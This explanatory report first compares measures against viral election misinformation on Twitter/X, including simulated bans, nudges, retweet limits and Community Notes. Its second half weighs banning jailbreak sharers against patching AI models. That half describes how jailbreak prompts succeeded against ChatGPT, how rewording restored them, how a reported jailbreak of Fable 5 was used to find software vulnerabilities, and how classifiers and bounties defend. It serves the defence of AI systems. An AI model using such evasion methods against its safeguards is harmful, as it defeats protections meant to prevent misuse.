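In a simulation of false stories about the 2020 US election, persuading everyone on Twitter to share them 10% less worked about as well as banning 1,504 accounts. Neither came close to stopping the stories. Measures that reach every user don't require a platform to identify the main spreaders, but the realistic measures tend to be weak or late.

### A simulation of the 2020 election

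Bak-Coleman and colleagues ran this simulation for *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, using a model they adapted from research on superspreading in disease. They fitted the model to about 10.5 million posts from 454 bursts of activity about stories that election monitors had flagged as false or misleading.

The model divides each burst into five-minute steps. When accounts post about a story, their followers see it, which raises the story's virality, v, a hidden score for how much attention it is getting. Virality also fades as the story runs out of new people to reach and other topics compete with it:

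new v = (old v × decay) + log(total followers of the accounts that just posted)

expected posts in the next step = exp(α + βv)

α sets the background level of posting, and β sets how strongly attention leads to more posts. The number of posts varies around its expected value according to a negative binomial distribution. This distribution describes posts per five minutes, not new sharers per sharer, so it gives no estimate of k.

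With no measures in place, the simulated bursts added up to 10.8 million posts, close to the real total. The researchers then changed the model to represent each measure:

| Measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Removing all posts about a story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Removing all posts about a story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cutting virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Nudging users to share 5% less | 15.2% |
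| Nudging users to share 10% less | 26.4% |
| Nudging users to share 20% less | 40.3% |
| Banning verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |

Nudges, such as prompts to think about accuracy, reduce sharing by more than their direct effect because someone who doesn't share a story also doesn't expose their followers to it. The average cascade size is 1/(1 − R), so if R is 0.78, lowering it by 10% shrinks the average cascade from 4.5 sharers to 3.4, a fall of 26%.

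A platform can also cut virality without deleting anything, for example by no longer recommending a story. In the simulation, a 10% cut did nearly as much as deleting every post. But 10% is a large cut here, because the simulation calculates virality by adding up logarithms of follower counts. If the accounts posting in one step have a million followers between them, reducing the logarithm by 10% has the same effect as removing 75% of those followers, whereas a 10% nudge removes only 10% of them.

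Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that banning the 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021 cut posts by 30%, with a margin of error from 10.2% to 22.7%. The estimate lies outside that range, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Banning accounts after three false stories had a large effect only when the rule covered everyone with more than about 10,000 followers, which would mean banning tens of thousands of people.

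DeVerna and colleagues counted only retweets of links to low-credibility sites, and deleting ten accounts removed 34.6% of them. The effects in this study look small by comparison, but they are measured across everything people posted about a story, including replies.

The largest falls in the table assume that a platform catches every burst. If it removed posts after four hours in only a fifth of bursts, and those bursts were of average size, the total would fall by about 11%. Checking a claim can also take longer than four hours. A claim that vote counts look statistically odd, for instance, may need a statistician to examine the data. Nudges can work without anyone checking the claim, but experiments suggest that they improve people's ability to recognise false information by only 10% to 20%.

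The researchers therefore tried a combination of modest measures, which cut posts by 53.3%. The combination included a 10% nudge, the existing bans, and a three-strikes rule for accounts that were verified or had over 100,000 followers. It also slowed 5% of content after two hours and removed a fifth of that content after four hours.

Most of the fall must have come from the population-wide nudge and the targeted bans, since even stopping 5% of content completely would prevent only about 5% of posts. If the nudge and the existing bans worked independently, they would leave 74% × 70%, or 52%, of posts. The combined result therefore also depends on the doubtful 30% figure for the bans. A stronger version of the combination, with a 20% nudge and a three-strikes rule for accounts with over 50,000 followers, cut posts by 63%.

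The model has limits that could change the comparison. Like the dismantling analyses, it assumes that nobody replaces a banned account. The totals include replies from people disputing a story, so each predicted fall would include some lost criticism. The researchers excluded the long-running claims about Dominion voting machines. Their model assumes that earlier posts drive later ones, so it would probably fail for stories that keep spreading because the news media cover them. Nobody has tested its predictions in practice, which would require a platform to try the measures on millions of users.

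### Limits that few people would reach

A rule that applies to every user can still affect only a few of them. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues calculated what would have happened in their panel of American voters if Twitter had limited everyone to 50, 100 or 200 retweets a day. Such a limit is well suited to restraining supersharers because they mostly retweet.

| | 50 a day | 100 a day | 200 a day |
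|---|---|---|---|
| Supersharers affected | 87.7% | 65.0% | 34.7% |
| Heaviest sharers of reliable political news affected | 47.7% | 20.9% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary panel members affected | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Supersharers' fake news posts removed | 42.4% | 26.6% | 12.5% |
| Supersharers' other posts removed | 45.6% | 30.0% | 14.7% |

Supersharers posted 80% of the panel's fake news links, so the limit of 50 would have removed at least a third of the total. That is about half the reduction from suspending the August supersharers in the earlier test. But the limit doesn't require identifying supersharers or judging which links are fake, and everyone keeps their account.

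The limit also doesn't distinguish fake news from other posts. At all three levels, supersharers would lose a slightly larger share of their other posts than of their fake news posts. It would also restrict many people it isn't meant for. A limit of 50 would affect about 1,850 supersharers and about 5,300 of the heaviest sharers of reliable news. A limit of 200 would affect about 730 and 860, respectively. Raising the limit makes it more selective but removes most of its effect.

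The calculation assumes that every retweet over the limit disappears. But the average supersharer would have reached the limit of 50 on only 36 of the 122 days in the study, and could have moved the excess retweets to the other 86. People could also avoid the limit by copying a link into a new post or opening a second account. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which the platform tells users that they have shared a lot in a short time and invites them to post more later.

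### Corrections written by users

Community Notes, the volunteer-written corrections on X, reach everyone who sees a post. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, examined 237,677 posts with notes and found that showing a note reduced later reposts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports a smaller effect on deletions, with authors 32% more likely to delete posts that had public notes.

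In a separate analysis of 40,074 posts, reposts fell by 46%, likes by 44% and replies by 23%, but views fell by only 14%. People seem to be much less willing to share a post once it has a note, while X still shows it to almost as many users, though they also see the correction.

All these figures describe what happens after a note appears, but Chuai and colleagues warn that notes may come too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest. In the election simulation, stopping a story after four hours prevented 56% of posts. As a rough estimate, a note that arrived then and cut later sharing by 62% would prevent about 34% of all posts, compared with 58% if it arrived after half an hour. A single post probably fades faster than a whole story, so a late note would probably prevent an even smaller share of its spread.

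Many notes take longer than four hours, and most never appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that only 10% of notes were rated helpful enough to appear, and that this share was falling. If one misleading post in ten received a note after four hours, and those posts were otherwise typical, total sharing would fall by about 3%. Coverage may be worse on other platforms. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that Instagram's version covered 3% of the false posts one fact-checking site had debunked.

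In July 2026, Elon Musk announced that X would message users about posts that receive a Community Note. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, points out that X seems to have done this before. A message can correct a user's belief, but by then their followers may have seen the post.

### Notes written by AI

AI programs have been writing Community Notes on X since late 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes in the seven months to March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. X showed users 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the notes that people wrote. The AI writers were also about three times as likely as people to say that a post contained altered or synthetic media, so they may be particularly useful against AI-generated fakes.

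AI-written notes took almost as long to get a verdict as human-written ones, because people still had to rate every note. The median time from writing to first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. One verdict in ten took about 45 hours or more. These figures exclude the time before a note is written, which AI could still shorten.

The number of available raters also limits how many notes appear. AI notes required fewer ratings, 304 for each note shown compared with 908 for human notes. But raters often complained that AI notes were unnecessary, including some that fact-checked an obvious joke.

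Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* how X tries to save raters' time, partly by filtering out some notes before people see them. Their evaluation in June 2026 found that AI notes supplemented human ones.

AI has also concentrated the writing of corrections among very few contributors. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that now dominate the program. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but a fault or policy change in a few AI writers could affect a large share of corrections.

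DiResta's own bot also struggled because many local government websites block bots and, when a rumour is new, often nobody has yet established what happened. Even a well-supported note can fail to appear if the topic is partisan enough. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, right-wing influencers and Musk spread claims that officials were rigging the count. Fact-checkers responded quickly, and both people and AI programs wrote notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. Notes may therefore be least available for the kind of political misinformation that supersharers spread most.

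### Choosing whom to warn or recruit

A platform could target selected people without punishing them, by warning them about a false claim before it reaches them. Psychologists call this prebunking. Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues (2025) simulated it in *Network Prebunking Problem*, using two networks they built from records of Twitter users sharing news, the larger of which had 75,915 members.

Each simulated user who met a false story believed and shared it with probability q, and otherwise recognised it as false and shared a correction. A warning lowered a person's q by about half on average. The researchers estimated q from past sharing:

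q = (false stories shared + 1) / (all stories shared + 2)

A user whose only shared story was false would have a q of 2/3, and one who had shared ten stories, all false, would have a q of 11/12.

Warning up to 200 people at random achieved practically nothing, which is unsurprising because they made up less than 1% of either network. Warning the most gullible or most connected people helped a little. The best method was to warn people who were both gullible and likely to encounter the story, since gullible people it never reaches don't need the warning and sceptics who see it would probably reject it anyway.

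The advantage shrank as the estimates of gullibility became less accurate. That could be a serious problem, because most users had shared only one story, which is little evidence of how gullible they are. The model is also based on a favorable assumption about corrections, that anyone who hears one before the false story always accepts it. Even so, Furutani and colleagues acknowledge that warnings may suppress a story less than blocking accounts would, since people can ignore a warning and share the story anyway.

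Choosing carefully whom to warn matters most when each warning takes a lot of effort, as when people have to play a game that teaches them how manipulation works. A short message takes so little effort that a platform could show it to everyone.

A platform could also recruit people to spread corrections. Ghorbani, Jiao and Zhou (2026), in *Locating Debunkers for Rumor Mitigation in Directed Networks*, simulated a rumour on ten real networks, with 1% of users starting it and 0.1% acting as debunkers. The users with the most followers may share many of them, so the researchers' method balances a candidate's importance in the network against the new audience they would add. A candidate gets full credit for reaching someone no debunker reaches yet, but only a quarter of that for someone one debunker already covers.

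On a network from Google+, a former social network, the rumour reached 8.1% of users when debunkers were chosen by follower numbers and 3.3% when they were chosen by the new method. On a Twitter network, the difference was much smaller, at 7.7% and 6.8%. On several other networks, the rumour hardly spread beyond the people who started it, whichever debunkers the researchers chose. These results compare ways of choosing debunkers, so they don't show how much recruiting debunkers helps compared with recruiting none. The new method also outperformed the others less consistently when the debunkers started later.

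### Comparing the measures

The effects in this table come from simulations, calculations on past data and observed posts, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Effect | Speed | Errors | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the main spreaders (targeted) | 67% fewer fake news links in a test on past data, if nobody fills the gap | Slow, because accounts need a record first | Also removes many harmless posts | Hard for people who would lose a large following, easy for operators with spare accounts |
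| Warning selected people or recruiting debunkers (targeted) | Modest in simulations | Warnings come before exposure; debunkers work best if they start early | A misdirected warning does little harm | Easy to ignore |
| Removing every post about a story (population-wide) | 94% fewer posts after 30 minutes, 56% after four hours | Depends on how quickly someone checks the claim | Can delete true claims and criticism | Fairly easy, using screenshots or links to other sites |
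| Nudging everyone to share 10% less (population-wide) | 26% fewer posts in a simulation | Immediate | Few, since users can still post | Easy to ignore |
| Limiting retweets to 50 a day (population-wide) | At least a third fewer fake news links | Immediate once a user reaches the limit | Removes as much other content as fake news | Easy, using new posts or a second account |
| Community Notes (population-wide) | 46% to 62% fewer reposts after a note appears | Usually hours | Most notes never appear, and some target jokes | Fairly easy, by posting the claim again without the note |

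An operator who uses AI agents to run thousands of accounts can have each one post only two or three times. An account like this would never reach a retweet limit and might never get a third strike. Notes and limits on a story's reach don't depend on an account's record, so they can still work against an account's first post.

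## For jailbreaks, is it better to ban the sharers or to fix the model?

Fixing the model usually does more than banning sharers, because it can make a jailbreak prompt useless to everyone who has a copy, including people who never posted anything. Bans and bounties help mainly with the small number of people who discover new jailbreaks. Neither approach does much about open-weight models.

### One change for every user

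A company that hosts a model can fix it so that a jailbreak prompt stops working on it for everyone on the same day, even if thousands of people have copies of the prompt. A false story can't be stopped this way, because a correction has to reach people one at a time, and each of them can ignore it.

The amount of misuse that a prompt makes possible is

successful misuses = (attempts using the prompt) × (share of attempts that succeed)

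Suspending sharers reduces the number of jailbreak attempts, while fixing the model reduces the fraction that succeed. If that fraction falls from 80% to 1%, successful misuse falls by almost 99%, even if people keep sharing the prompt as much as before.

The fix has to come quickly, though. Suppose people make 100 attempts with a new prompt in its first week, and the number doubles every week. A fix at the end of the fourth week would come after 1,500 attempts. If suspending the main sharers kept attempts at 100 a week, reaching 1,500 would take 15 weeks. Slowing the spread is therefore useful mostly because it gives the company more time to fix the model.

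### The ChatGPT update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the jailbreak prompts they had collected, five from each of the 11 largest families, on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade its models to answer. With an early version of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, the prompts got an answer 69% of the time on average. After OpenAI updated the model on 6 November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Rewording the most effective prompts restored much of their success.

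The earlier version had answered about 41% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak, partly because some were fairly tame requests for legal advice or campaign emails. After the update, most of the jailbreak prompts got answers less often than asking directly had before. This suggests that the updated model was detecting the prompts themselves, which would explain why rewording them helped.

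OpenAI had also been slow to block known jailbreaks. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. Separate filters helped little. The best of the three that Shen and colleagues tried lowered the success rate by only nine percentage points.

A fix also protects only the model that receives it. Most of the prompts were written for ChatGPT, but the most effective ones succeeded at least 91% of the time on four models from other developers.

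### Fixing a whole class from one example

A company can respond to rewording by blocking variations of a jailbreak before anyone has tried them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six kinds of jailbreak. They started with one successful example of each kind and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones. They used these, along with harmless requests, to train a filter that checks each request before it reaches the model.

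Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate by 99.6% for the same kinds of jailbreak and by 93.6% for altered versions it had not seen. Without the generated examples, jailbreaks of both sorts succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of examples. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

The formula for suspended accounts, d/(d + L), also applies to jailbreaks. Here L is the number of days a jailbreak works before the company blocks it, and d is the number of days people take to find another. If d is seven, cutting L from 30 to two raises the share of time without a working jailbreak from 19% to 78%. The real share would be lower if several jailbreaks worked at once.

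L depends on how quickly the company notices a jailbreak as well as how quickly it trains a filter. Peng and colleagues assumed the company could recognise harmful answers after sending them. They also used published kinds of jailbreak, and warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design jailbreaks that evade it.

### Filters that check every conversation

A company can also try to increase d by making new jailbreaks harder to find. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise harmful material. One checks the user's request, and the other the answer as the main model writes it. The classifiers are trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow, so the developer can change the rules and generate new examples when a new threat appears.

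*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The system judges each answer together with the request that led to it. The first check adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations that the main model has already made. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more capable classifier. The two checks tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two classifiers of the same type.

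Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one high-risk flaw, meaning a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a jailbreak that did this for all eight.

Testers had found 13 high-risk flaws in the previous system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new system would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by luck alone. The new system is probably harder to break, but a single flaw is too few to show how much harder. With considerable effort, experts outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions for an intermediate version.

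The system rarely interferes with ordinary users. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, and some of those flags were presumably correct. The earlier 2025 system had flagged 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of that older design flagged only 0.073%, so the new design may explain little of the improvement.

### The cost to ordinary users

Filters that cover more subjects interrupt people much more often. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure, because one session can contain many queries.

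When a filter triggers, a less capable Claude model answers instead. A user flagged by mistake therefore gets a worse answer, while one banned by mistake loses access altogether.

Some people had far more trouble than average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results, rather than delay it by weeks or months while improving the filter. An August update cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there.

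The first reported jailbreak of Fable 5 shows how disruptive a response can be. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

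Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. All its users had lost the model for nearly three weeks because of one jailbreak, which had exposed only capabilities that several weaker models also had.

Later versions seem to have improved on both counts. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, and the model's filters flagged fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Most of these results come from Anthropic's assessments of its own models. Government researchers also tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong.

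### Banning the people who misuse a model

Suspending someone from Reddit stops them from posting prompts there, but that person can still use the prompts. An AI company can stop that use, whether or not the person has ever shared a prompt. How much this achieves depends on how much of the misuse comes from a few accounts, which can't be determined by counting who posted prompts.

Bans look most useful against people who search for new jailbreaks. Testers in Cunningham and colleagues' study made about 114 attempts an hour, and finding the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours, or roughly 3,400 attempts at that pace. Someone who copies a finished prompt may need only one. A company that bans accounts after repeated suspicious attempts would therefore catch many more searchers than copiers, and would increase d by interrupting the search. Searchers can open new accounts, but each new account gives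 the company another chance to notice them.

Banning people after a single flag would be a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 39% chance of at least one flag, but only about a one in 5,800 chance of five or more. Errors may not be independent, though. A toxicology student may ask similar questions every day and set off the filter every time, so a person should probably look at the conversations before the company bans anyone.

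A company can also single out the users it trusts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. This lets the toxicologist get past the filter without weakening it for everyone else. But the company has to check applicants carefully, because an approved criminal would not need a jailbreak for much of what the filter blocks.

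### Closing sites and paying finders

Closing a forum or collection site can hide prompts from the company that needs to block them. Peng and colleagues' method needs only one example of a jailbreak, and the company can find examples on a public forum.

Suppose 1,000 people can see a prompt on a public site, and the company blocks it after three days. That gives 3,000 person-days of access. If closing the site instead moves the prompt to a private group of 50 people, where it lasts 200 days, the total is 10,000, so closure makes matters worse. Closing the site is better if the company responds slowly, as OpenAI apparently did in 2023, or if the site's users don't regroup elsewhere.

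Bug bounties avoid this problem by paying people to report flaws privately. Cunningham and colleagues recruited testers this way, and in mid-2026 Anthropic opened a bounty programme on HackerOne, which handles such reports, for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that involve hacking. With a bounty, the company also doesn't have to work out who finds the most flaws, because those people come forward themselves.

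Whether a bounty works depends on who finds a flaw first. If nine out of ten people who could find it would report it, and all are equally likely to be first, a malicious person finds it first 10% of the time. If half would report it, the figure is 50%. Peng and colleagues add that well-meaning finders need to use methods similar to those of malicious ones, or they will report different flaws.

Outside experts working inside the company can also look for flaws before a model's release, when the public can't yet exploit them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have.

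### Models that nobody can patch

No company can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Some of these models hardly need a jailbreak. Dolly, an open model from 2023, answered 86% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without one. Banning sharers would make little difference to a model like that, and a fix would reach only people who chose to install it.

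How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity. For some tasks there is no gap. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found, according to the Amazon report.

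A draft scale from Anthropic and its partners takes this into account when rating how serious a jailbreak for hacking is. It adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the others. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

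By the same reasoning, a jailbreak of the best closed model matters less once an open-weight model can do the same things without a jailbreak. If open-weight models stay about six months behind, fixing the closed model keeps its most dangerous hacking abilities out of general reach for about that long. Software companies could use that time to find and repair flaws in their own products.

### When one user does most of the harm

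Only the last of the four scores on that scale measures how available a jailbreak is. Suspending sharers and closing sites can lower that score, but not the other three. A jailbreak that one person keeps secret may therefore be more dangerous than one that thousands have copied.

Suppose 1,000 people have a working prompt. Of these, 999 use it for something minor, such as writing crude jokes, and do one unit of harm each. The other person uses it to plan an attack that does 10,000 units of harm. A measure that stops 800 of the minor users cuts the number of users by 80% but the harm by only 7%. Stopping the attacker would cut the harm by 91%.

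Filters also apply to the dangerous user, but they may not stop someone persistent. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The chance is lower if they reuse the same prompt, because a filter that blocks the first attempt will probably block most of the others. A hundred blocked attempts also give the company good reason to ban the account, so filters and bans work better together.

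Peng and colleagues argue that rapid patching suits misuse where each failure does little damage or the attacker needs the model's help over a long period. If a prompt produces spam, for example, a company can block it after a few hundred messages with little harm done. Patching may not be enough when a single answer could do great damage, because the first success may come before the company knows about the problem.

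Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that many people would like to kill on a large scale. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that if they had an easy way to do it, "sooner or later one of them will do it". If he is right, cutting the number of people with a working jailbreak from 1,000 to 200 would offer little reassurance.

For harm of this kind, the safeguards have to work before the model reaches the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Johnson reports that Amodei also wrote in the essay, published on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were not yet good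 enough for more capable models. While a model is held back, the public can't jailbreak it or benefit from it.
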